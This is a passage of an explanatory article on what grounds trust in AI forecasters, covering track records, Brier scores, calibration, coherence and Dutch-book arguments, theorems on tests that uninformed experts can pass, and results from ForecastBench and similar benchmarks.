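# Track record and internal coherence as grounds for trusting an AI forecaster

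## Forecasts, outcomes and the two grounds for trust

An AI forecaster is a language model, alone or combined with search tools and other software, that gives probabilities for future events. Asked whether a bill will pass this year, it might return a probability of 0.35. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best of these systems had probably matched the accuracy of superforecasters by July 2026. Superforecasters are people whose tournament results place them among the most accurate human forecasters.

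Anyone who wants to act on an AI forecast needs a reason to trust it. One ground is the forecaster's track record, meaning its scores on earlier questions that have resolved, or been settled as yes or no. The other is coherence, meaning that its probabilities for logically related questions fit together. A track record takes time to build, and for some questions it never becomes available. Users can check coherence on the day of the forecast, but a coherent forecaster may still be badly wrong.

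### From question to probability

In the simplest setup, the model is given only the question. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. The models returned one probability per question and had no search tools, so they could draw only on their training.

Other forecasters receive more information. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the question, the criteria for settling it, and the forecast and resolution dates, and let it search for news published before the forecast date. The model returned a probability between 0 and 1, a short explanation, up to five reasons on each side and a list of uncertainties.

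*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents independently research the same question, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found, and each produces a probability. A supervising model then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If it has high confidence in its revised probability, the system uses that; otherwise, it uses the plain average of the ten. Because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 0.5, the system then moves the result away from 0.5 by multiplying its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by √3. This turns 0.70 into about 0.81.

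A forecasting model with tools can do far more work than one without. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for forecasting agents, a model without tools produces its forecast in a single call, while a model with tools may make up to 400 calls per forecast step. The user's wait is still short. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander recounts asking a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. It took five minutes and cost $8.

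A track record therefore applies to a model together with the setup it was used in. *FutureEval* (2026), a benchmark from the forecasting platform Metaculus, has a leaderboard for plain models on a fixed prompt and separate tournaments for the bots that developers build.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of a track record is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to a strike that happens and 0.3 to a merger that does not. The squared differences are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their mean, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and one that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25.

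Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the measure for weather forecasts. His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at double the modern figure. He wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed, and a little algebra shows why this one does not. If a forecaster holds probability q and states p, its expected score is

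q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p = q. The expected score is therefore best when the forecaster reports its actual probability, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Brier wrote that anyone who hopes to improve their score by exaggerating to zero or one "is fooling nobody but himself". If the forecaster's actual probability is 0.7, its expected score is 0.21 when it reports 0.7 and a worse 0.30 when it reports 1.

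A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the questions were. In Brier's own example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, and a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. Li and colleagues made the same comparison for language models. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025 onwards, a constant forecast equal to the share of yes outcomes scored 0.216, and the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The models had the text of each question, but they improved on the constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033, even though the training data of some of them ran past June 2025.

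Search can greatly improve a system's forecasts. Alur and colleagues ran their system on prediction markets that were still open, 64 of which closed within days. On those 64, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is worse than forecasting 0.5 every time. Averaging several runs gives a smaller but reliable improvement. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and datasets, a single run scored 0.118 and the mean of ten runs scored 0.114. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has reported its results as a Brier Index, on which coin-flip guessing scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. The new scale leaves the rankings unchanged, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes.

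### Calibration and telling events apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) illustrates this with an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, the second because it rains on half the days, but only the first helps someone choose a dry day for a picnic.

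The Brier score distinguishes them because it is the sum of two parts. The calibration part measures how far each stated probability is from the frequency of rain on the days given that probability. The refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes were among days given the same probability. Foster and Hart add a third forecaster, who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days.

| Forecast on odd / even days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
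|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is badly calibrated but still far better than the second, because it sorts the days perfectly and only labels them wrongly. Someone who noticed the pattern could relabel its forecasts and have a perfect source. The second forecaster always gives 50%, so relabelling its forecasts would add no information. More generally, a forecaster that always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is calibrated but gives no information about any particular day. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) notes that randomised strategies can achieve calibration with no knowledge of what produces the outcomes, and therefore concludes that calibration alone cannot identify expertise.

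Allan Murphy published a finer decomposition in 1973, in which the score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus the variance of the outcomes. (The literature calls the middle term "resolution", a word also used for the settling of a question.) Li and colleagues report 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193 for Claude Opus on the later questions. The model was fairly well calibrated, but its discrimination between likely and unlikely events was weak, lowering the score by only 0.034 out of a possible 0.215.

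### Coherence and its elementary rules

A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Yuan and colleagues illustrate incoherence with an election. A candidate who wins by at least 5 points has also won by at least 1, so the larger win cannot be more likely. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.40 to a win by at least 1 point and 0.50 to a win by at least 5, we can tell before the votes are counted that at least one of the numbers is wrong, but we can't tell which from the contradiction alone.

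A consistency check measures how far a forecaster's answers to logically related questions violate the rule that links them. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) ask each question separately so that the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. They use ten rules. The table lists five of the most common, along with the partition rule that Yuan and colleagues test.

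| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Nesting: A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.50 for A, 0.40 for B |
| Partition: exactly one of several events must happen | The probabilities sum to 1 | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.5 and 0.4 for the events, 0.6 for either, 0.1 for both |
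| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.5 for A, when the right side comes to 0.4 |

The last two rules involve conditional forecasts, which are probabilities for one event on the assumption that another occurs.

Language models give slightly different answers from run to run, so a strict coherence test would fail all of them. Paleka and colleagues remark that an election model is not worthless because it puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next. They count a check as failed only when the violation is at least as serious as answering 0.5 to a question and 0.6 to its negation.

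A forecaster can also pass a batch of coherence checks without being coherent. Suppose it gives each of three candidates a 0.5 probability of winning a race that only one can win. Any two of these forecasts pass the test that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events sum to no more than 1, but all three sum to 1.5. Testers can check only some of the relations among a forecaster's answers, so they may miss contradictions in the rest.

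### How the two grounds come apart

A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question, including compound ones, satisfies seven of the ten rules that Paleka and colleagues use. For example, its probabilities for an event and its negation sum to 1, it never gives a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that contains it, and it satisfies the rule of expected evidence. It fails only where probabilities have to multiply or where the probabilities of mutually exclusive parts have to add up. It would pass those rules too if it treated simple, logically unrelated questions as independent tosses of a fair coin, giving 0.25 to two events together and 0.75 to at least one of them. It would then be fully coherent, but its forecasts would use no information about the world, and its Brier score on the simple questions would be 0.25.

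A forecaster that gives 0.97 to an event that happens and 0.05 to its negation is incoherent, because the two answers sum to 1.02, but it is also accurate, with squared errors of 0.0009 and 0.0025. Real systems also combine accuracy with incoherence, sometimes with larger gaps. The GPT-5.1 forecaster of Yuan and colleagues scored 0.152 on ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026, much better than constant guessing. Its nested answers were out of order by only about 0.02 on average, but the sum of its answers to a question and the negation differed from 1 by about 0.22 (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

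The two grounds are related. True probabilities obey every rule of coherence, so any violation means that at least one forecast is wrong. Incoherent odds also expose a forecaster to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses it money whatever happens, and some coherent set of probabilities would score better under every possible outcome. But coherent forecasts can still be wrong, so the absence of contradictions shows only that a forecaster could be right.

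Psychologists who study human judgment drew this distinction long before language models existed. Kenneth Hammond called a judgment's fit with the facts correspondence, and its fit with other judgments and with the rules of logic and probability coherence. *The uses and abuses of the coherence* (Polonioli, 2015) examines how later researchers used the distinction. Followers of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky mostly compared people's answers with logic and probability theory, and found systematic errors. Researchers in the tradition of Egon Brunswik, and later Gerd Gigerenzer, looked at how well judgments matched the environment and rated people more favorably. Hammond argued that how competent people appear depends on which criterion the researcher picks. In his terms, a track record tests an AI forecaster for correspondence, and a consistency check tests it for coherence.

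### When questions resolve

How much each ground can contribute to trust depends on the question. Consistency can be checked without knowing the outcome, so in principle the check works for any question that is logically related to others. A track record can be built only from known outcomes, which take much longer to arrive for some questions than for others.

Some forecasting questions resolve within days or months, such as those about elections, share prices or the passage of a bill. Nearly all existing track records come from questions with a short horizon, meaning a short time between the forecast and its resolution. The question sets that Alur and colleagues took from ForecastBench include resolution dates as late as December 2050, but their scores are based on outcomes from between July 2024 and June 2025. Good Judgment, a company that sells the forecasts of human superforecasters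 and so has a stake in how they compare with AI, also notes that the resolved questions in ForecastBench lean towards the shortest horizons.

Other questions have clear criteria but a resolution date many years away. Alexander's question about colds will resolve in 2040. In the meantime, he asked a rival system, which gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster, who gave 5 to 10%. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring, but forecasters who rely on similar evidence can share a mistake. Li and colleagues found that the squared errors of different Claude models on the later questions had an average correlation of 0.75. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people about both long-term threats to humanity and nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the near-term questions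 had resolved by mid-2025. The questions about the end of the century are still decades from resolving.

A conditional question yields a score only if its condition comes true. If a forecaster predicts how the economy will fare if candidate A wins and if candidate B wins, at most one of the two forecasts can be scored. Paleka and colleagues give such questions a third result, "None", beside yes and no. Forecasting platforms also annul questions, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a public collection of forecasts from three AI companies, tracks annulments as well as resolutions.

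No one can score an answer to a counterfactual question, such as whether a war would have broken out without a certain treaty, because that history did not happen. Causal questions about policy have the same problem, even when they look like ordinary conditionals. Recessions may be common in years when central banks cut interest rates because banks cut rates when they see trouble coming. A forecaster could therefore accurately predict a recession given a cut without showing what the cut does. Astral Codex Ten suggests simply asking an AI forecaster for the causal answer, but concedes that there is no ironclad way to grade it.

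A question about human extinction has a definite answer, but people can score it only if the answer is no. A forecaster that always gave extinction a probability of 0 would therefore have a perfect record on these questions, however large the danger had been.

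## What theory guarantees for coherent forecasts and for good records

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that if forecasts are incoherent, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit from them, and some other set of forecasts would score better however events turn out. Theorems about track records are less encouraging. Since the late 1990s, statisticians and economists have found that a forecaster who knows nothing about its subject can still pass many of the tests people might use to recognise expertise.

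### Coherence and the sure loss

Suppose one of two parties must win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 60% chance (Paleka and colleagues also use this example). A bettor treats each probability as the price of a contract that pays one dollar if that party wins, and sells the forecaster both contracts for 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 dollars. Whichever party wins, the bettor pays out one dollar and keeps 0.20. If the forecaster had given each party 40%, the bettor would have bought both contracts for 0.80 and again made 0.20.

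De Finetti proved that a Dutch book of this kind exists exactly when the forecasts are incoherent. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states the theorem for any finite collection of events with known logical relations. A bet with stake b on an event with stated probability p costs bp and returns b if the event occurs, so the bettor gains b(1 − p) or loses bp. A negative stake is a bet against the event.

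If forecasts are coherent, no combination of bets can guarantee a profit against the forecaster. When the forecasts all come from one probability distribution, every bet that uses them as prices has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, because p × b(1 − p) − (1 − p) × bp = 0 for a bet of size b at price p. Any combination of these bets also has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every outcome.

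The converse has a geometric proof. We can plot the two forecasts as a point in a plane, where the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The coherent forecasts are the points on the line segment between those outcomes, and (0.6, 0.6) lies off it. The direction from the segment to the point gives the bettor's stakes; here, the bettor sells equal amounts of both contracts. With more events, the segment becomes a solid whose corners are the possible outcomes, and the same argument works for any point outside it.

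The guaranteed profit also measures how far the forecasts are from coherence. The most a bettor can guarantee per dollar of total stake equals the smallest adjustment that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In the example, that adjustment is 0.10, because moving both forecasts to 0.5 makes them coherent. The bettor made $0.20 because the two contracts had a total stake of $2. Andrews and Sarkar use the guaranteed profit per dollar of total stake to compare language models.

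The theorem assumes that the forecaster will take either side of any bet at its stated prices and accept all the bets together. AI forecasters that only answer questions don't do this, and Andrews and Sarkar treat the profits as a measure of incoherence rather than as money anyone could collect. They also point out that a dogmatic forecaster is safe from a Dutch book. If it is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%, its forecasts are coherent. People who bet against it would almost certainly win, but they would not win in every logically possible outcome.

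### Coherence and accuracy

Building on de Finetti's work, the philosopher James Joyce argued in 1998 that incoherent probabilities are defective even if nobody bets on them, because some coherent alternative is closer to the truth whatever happens.

In the election, the squared error is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 for the winner's forecast and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 for the loser's, so the incoherent pair has a total of 0.52 whichever party wins. Moving both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whichever party wins. Statisticians say the second pair dominates the first. The table compares these two pairs with two other coherent ones.

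| Forecasts for first / second party | Total squared error if the first wins | If the second wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.6 (incoherent) | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The improvement follows from Pythagoras's theorem. Total squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The nearest coherent point to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Moving from the first point to the second is at right angles to the line of coherent forecasts, so it reduces the squared distance to both ends of that line, which are the two possible outcomes, by 0.02. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extend this argument to any number of events. They prove that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores strictly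 better in every possible outcome, and that no such alternative exists for a coherent set.

Only coherent pairs that give the first party between about 0.49 and 0.51 are guaranteed to score better than 0.6/0.6 whichever party wins. Lowering just the second forecast to 0.4 also removes the contradiction, but it makes the score worse if the second party wins. The coherent pair 0.9/0.1 scores 1.62 in that case, about three times the error of 0.6/0.6, and does better on average only if the first party's true chance of winning is above about 69%. Even the guaranteed improvement only reduces the error from 0.52 to 0.50, and reducing it further takes information about the election.

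The theorem also does not identify a single correct repair. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster that gives 0.95 to an event and 0.55 to a broader event that includes it. Changing these forecasts to 0.60 and 0.90 would lower the total error in all three possible cases: from 0.205 to 0.17 if both events happen, from 1.105 to 0.37 if only the broader one does, and from 1.205 to 1.17 if neither does. Changing both forecasts to 0.75 would also lower it in every case, to 0.125, 0.625 and 1.125 respectively. The first repair has the lower error if only the broader event happens, and the second has the lower error otherwise.

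The result also depends on the score. If we add up absolute errors instead of squared ones, 0.6/0.6 and 0.5/0.5 both total 1.00, so the coherent pair loses its advantage. Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. Predd and colleagues show that a forecaster who believes 0.60 expects an error of 0.48 from reporting 0.60 and 0.47 from reporting 0.65, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Their theorem covers continuous proper scores that are summed over the events. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that later work dropped the requirement that scores be summed, and replaces continuity with the weakest condition under which the theorem holds.

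Different proper scores can also lead to different repairs. Suppose the forecasts for the two parties are 0.9 and 0.3. Under squared error, the nearest coherent pair is 0.80/0.20. Under the logarithmic score, where the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it is about 0.82/0.18.

### The objection from logical omniscience

Both theorems start from a list of events whose logical relations someone has already worked out. A fully coherent forecaster must do much more, giving probability 1 to every logical and mathematical truth and equal probabilities to any two equivalent statements, even if nobody has noticed that they are equivalent. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and many object that no finite reasoner could meet such a standard. For example, a sensible person who has not calculated some remote decimal digit of π might give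 probability 0.1 that it is a 7, but full coherence requires a probability of 1 if it is a 7 and 0 if it is not.

Everyday forecasting raises the same difficulty. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine in more than a billion ways, and to be coherent, a forecaster's probabilities for all compound questions about those events must fit a single distribution over the combinations. A forecaster might satisfy every rule it can check and still violate one that takes a long derivation to find.

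The usual reply is to limit the demand to relations that people can recognise. The bettor faces the same limit, since only someone who has calculated the digit of π can exploit a price of 0.1. Andrews and Sarkar define coherence relative to a chosen list of events, and adding events to the list can raise their measure but never lower it. Limiting the demand this way weakens coherence as a ground for trust, because a forecaster that passes is shown to be coherent only for the relations on the list. But a forecaster still has no excuse for 0.6/0.6, where finding the contradiction takes one addition. The objection is stronger when a check depends on subtle wording or several steps of deduction, because a forecaster that knows a great deal about the events may still fail by reasoning too little.

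### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved a theorem that connects coherence with track records. It concerns a forecaster that starts with one coherent distribution over all possible sequences of weather. Each day, the forecaster updates on the weather so far by the rules of probability and forecasts the next day. The theorem shows that this forecaster must be certain that it will be calibrated in the long run. Its forecasts come from its own distribution, so in the long run it expects rain on about 30% of the days when it forecasts a 0.3 chance of rain.

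The theorem describes only what a coherent forecaster expects of itself, and its forecasts can still be wrong. Imagine a forecaster that treats each day's weather as the toss of a fair coin, so it always forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain and is certain that half the days will be wet. In a desert it would be coherent but badly calibrated, and no run of dry days would change its forecasts, because its distribution treats past weather as irrelevant. Dawid wrote that his theorem had "destructive implications for the theory of coherence", since a coherent forecaster must be certain that it will be calibrated even though it plainly could fail to be. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* returns to his question of whether such certainty is rational. It shows that, for any fixed forecasting method, the sequences on which the method fails to be calibrated are typical in a topological sense.

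Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that coherent forecasters always expect to be calibrated if they learn every earlier outcome before making the next forecast, but not in general if they don't. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a new drug works for either 90% or 10% of patients, considers the two equally likely, and has to give probabilities for a thousand patients before seeing any results. The coherent forecast for each patient is 0.5, but the forecaster knows that the share of successes will be close to either 90% or 10%, so the forecasts are practically certain to be miscalibrated. Forecasters who answer many questions about the distant future are in a similar position, because no outcomes arrive to correct the assumptions their forecasts share.

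### Calibration without knowledge

A calibrated record is not strong evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing the subject. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does.

To be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes, the forecaster has to randomise. Suppose it follows a deterministic rule, and an imaginary opponent who knows the rule controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise. It then rains on exactly the days with low forecasts, so every forecast is off by at least 0.5. Oakes (1985) proved more generally that no deterministic rule can be calibrated on every sequence. Randomising defeats the opponent, who may know how likely the forecaster is to choose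 each number but must set the weather before the forecaster draws one.

Foster and Hart call some of the methods extremely simple and mention one called forecast hedging, which uses only the forecaster's own past results. For each number it uses as a forecast, the forecaster tracks how often the event happened. Suppose it has rained on 35% of the days when it forecast 0.3, and on 38% of the days when it forecast 0.4. The first number has been too low and the second too high, so today the forecaster picks one of the two at random. Rain would increase the error at 0.3 and reduce the error at 0.4, and a dry day would do the opposite. With the right odds, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors shrink relative to the growing number of days. Such a pair of neighbouring numbers always exists unless one of the numbers already matches its frequency, because a forecast of 0 can never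 be too high and a forecast of 1 can never be too low.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives another proof, which also helps to explain later results. It treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster who wants a low calibration error and an opponent who chooses the weather and wants a high one. If the opponent had to announce the odds it would use to choose the weather, the forecaster could work out each day's chance of rain and report it to the nearest 1/k. The expected calibration error would then be at most 1/k, which is small when k is large. By the minimax theorem of game theory, players who may randomise do equally well in such a game whoever announces a strategy first. So some randomised forecasting method must do just as well without the opponent's announcement, and therefore without knowing how the weather is chosen.

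Stricter calibration tests can catch more patterns. Suppose the weather repeats a cycle of two wet days and two dry days forever, and the forecaster always gives a 0.5 chance of rain. The forecasts match the frequencies overall, and on odd and even days separately. They fail a test that looks only at days following two dry ones, because it always rains on those days. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that a forecaster can pass every test on a countable list of this kind, including all those that a computer could carry out. Vovk and Shafer extended the result in 2005 to any statistical test that can be expressed as a strategy for betting against the forecaster.

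These guarantees hold only if the forecaster answers a long sequence of questions and learns each outcome before it gives the next forecast. If it must answer a thousand questions at once, it cannot correct itself along the way, so to be calibrated it would need at least a rough idea of how often such events happen. A good calibration score on a single batch of questions therefore shows some knowledge of the base rate, but not necessarily anything more.

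Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Suppose someone rates the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella at 3 and that of getting wet at 10. They should carry the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 30%. If it rains on 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, leaving the umbrella at home on those days was the right policy. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that, for any decision with bounded gains and losses, people who take the best action for each calibrated forecast could not have done better in the long run by switching to another action every time they saw that forecast. A better-informed forecaster could still have told them more, for example by identifying which of the days with a 20% forecast would be wet.

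Calibration can also be added afterwards. In their earlier work on calibeating, Foster and Hart take any forecaster and replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on previous days that had the same forecast. If it has rained on 40% of the days forecast at 70%, the next 70% becomes 40%. In the long run this removes the calibration part of the Brier score while keeping the original forecaster's sorting of days, again whatever the weather. Developers do something similar when they move a language model's probabilities away from 0.5. Good calibration may therefore come more from the adjustment than from the model's understanding of events.

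### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

Calibration is one case of a wider problem. Suppose a tester wants a test of whether an expert knows the true probabilities. The test must give a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes, using only those outcomes and the expert's forecasts along the way. An expert who gives the true probabilities must have a high probability of passing, say 95%, whatever those probabilities are. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an expert who knows only the test can pass every such test with the same 95% probability, whatever the outcomes are.

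A one-day test shows why. The tester may reject true forecasts at most 5% of the time. If the true probability of rain is 0.5, a test that rejects a forecast of 0.5 after rain would be wrong half the time, and so would a test that rejects it after a dry day. The test therefore has to pass everyone who says 0.5. Over many days the test can reject some forecasts on some sequences, so the expert needs a more careful strategy, but the argument from the game still works. If the opponent announced a lottery over several possible weather processes, the expert could calculate and report the resulting overall probabilities. These are the true probabilities for someone who doesn't know how the lottery came out, so a fair test must be likely to pass them. By the minimax theorem, the expert then has a randomised strategy that works even if the opponent doesn't announce the lottery.

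In *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) examined which of the conditions could be dropped and showed that a test can avoid the problem only if it uses predictions that depend on data not yet observed. An ordinary track record contains no such predictions. It has the expert's forecast for Wednesday given what happened on Monday and Tuesday, but not the forecast the expert would have made if Tuesday had been different.

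In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) construct a test that uses an expert's entire theory, including its predictions for histories that never happen. No matter how an ignorant expert randomises, there are sequences of outcomes on which it is certain to fail. An AI forecaster could in principle supply the necessary predictions, since a tester can give it invented histories and ask what it would forecast next. But the test has limited practical use. Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail it, or that a theory which passes must be close to the truth.

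Even a test that can eventually expose an ignorant expert may also take longer than the tester has. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) prove that, for any test that is likely to accept the truth, an ignorant expert can choose any number of periods, however large, and be likely to avoid rejection for that long.

These proofs assume that the tester accepts any process as possibly true. A tester who can rule out most processes in advance is in a stronger position. Olszewski and Sandroni give the example of a tester who knows that one of two theories is correct and that the two lead to clearly different data. An expert who has to guess between them will pass only about half the time. Some restrictions don't help enough, however. If the tester assumes only that the order of outcomes carries no information, as with repeated tosses of a coin of unknown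 bias, an ignorant expert can still delay rejection for any length of time, although *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) constructs a test for this case that works with unlimited data.

A tester can also use prior knowledge by assigning a probability to each possible process. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, shows that under general conditions such a tester can distinguish informed from uninformed experts with high probability, as judged by those prior probabilities. However, the test rejects informed experts when the tester would soon have learned the true probabilities without them.

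Cheating can also require an enormous amount of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra designed a quick test that an ignorant expert could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method could do efficiently when they published the test in 2009. In all these results, the expert knows the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass all fair tests at once, so a tester gains something by keeping the choice of test unpredictable.

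The strategies in the theorems are designed to pass a particular test, and the theorems give no reason to think that language models forecast this way. But a developer who selects or adjusts a model until it passes a known test can, without meaning to deceive anyone, end up with an AI forecaster that passes without having forecasting skill.

### Proper scores and rival forecasters

One reply is to use a proper score instead of a pass-or-fail test. Randomising can bring the calibration part of the Brier score to zero, but it cannot improve the refinement part, which depends on sorting likely events from unlikely ones. If each day's rain is an independent toss of a fair coin, no forecaster can expect to score below 0.25. Forecasters can do better when there is a pattern and they recognise it. Foster and Hart imagine a climate in which rain usually lasts exactly two days, so after a dry day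 followed by a wet one, the chance of rain the next day is 90%. The variance of that next day's outcome is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, compared with 0.25 for a coin toss.

A Brier score still has to be judged against the difficulty of the questions. Foster and Vohra point out in their 2011 survey that a tester would need to know in advance how unpredictable the events are to set the right threshold. They consider proper scores a good way to compare two forecasters, but not to validate one forecaster against an unknown process.

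Comparing forecasters avoids this difficulty because a rival can show that better forecasts were possible. Suppose that a hidden coin toss each morning sets the chance of rain at either 90% or 10%. One forecaster cannot see the coin and forecasts 50% every day. To anyone who sees only the weather, each day appears to have an independent 50% chance of rain, so the forecast is correct and no fair test of this forecaster alone is likely to reject it. A second forecaster sees the coin and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly. Its expected Brier score is 0.09, which is better than the first forecaster's 0.25.

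Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, prove that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed. The test requires no prior knowledge of the true process and no predictions about histories that did not happen, and reaches any desired reliability within a fixed time. Foster and Vohra note that it amounts to comparing likelihoods, the probabilities that each expert gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. In the example, the ratio of the informed forecaster's likelihood to its rival's is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 each day the more likely weather occurs and by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 each day it does not. If the more likely weather occurs on eighteen of twenty days, the ratio reaches about 1,570 to 1 in favour of the informed forecaster.

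Suppose one expert gives the true probabilities, and each expert is scored by the likelihood their forecasts gave to the observed outcomes. The chance that an uninformed rival's likelihood will ever reach twenty times the first expert's is at most one in twenty. This holds for any strategy the rival uses, including randomising. The rival can keep up only by making nearly the same forecasts, and then a user loses little by trusting the wrong expert.

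Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose a different comparison, cross-calibration, which checks whether each expert is calibrated on the days when the others made a particular forecast. The forecaster that always says 0.5 is calibrated overall but fails this test, because it rains on 90% of the days when its rival says 0.9. An expert who knows the true probabilities is guaranteed to pass, whatever the others do.

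These positive results assume that one of the experts knows the true probabilities and that the others cannot anticipate its forecasts. Foster and Vohra observe that if a forecaster knows both its rival's method and the rule for comparing them, the two together are another known test, so the earlier impossibility results apply. The contest may also have no informed expert. According to Foster and Vohra's survey, Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, studied tests that are supposed to select an expert only if it knows the truth, and showed that several ignorant experts, working independently, can all pass however the data turn out. Feinberg and Stewart have a variant of cross-calibration that several false experts cannot manipulate at the same time, but it sometimes fails experts who know the truth.

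## The record of AI forecasters on questions that have resolved

By the end of 2026, the main public contests no longer showed a clear difference between the best AI forecasters and the best human ones. Two of them, ForecastBench and FutureEval, score AI systems against skilled people on events that have not yet happened when they submit their forecasts. In the Metaculus Cup, bots and people compete on a single leaderboard.

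### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Software writes the dataset questions by filling in templates from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The market questions come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, and often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill in some ways, because dataset questions reward looking up data and working out base rates, and language models are unusually well suited to both.

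Each round has 250 questions of each kind, and forecasters who join at different times answer different rounds, so a plain Brier score would favour anyone who happened to get easy questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis that recomputes the leaderboard from its public code and data, explains how ForecastBench corrects for this on market questions. It subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due from the forecaster's squared error. Someone who gave 0.7 to an event that happened, when the market price was 0.6, gets 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. A negative result means the forecaster did better than the market.

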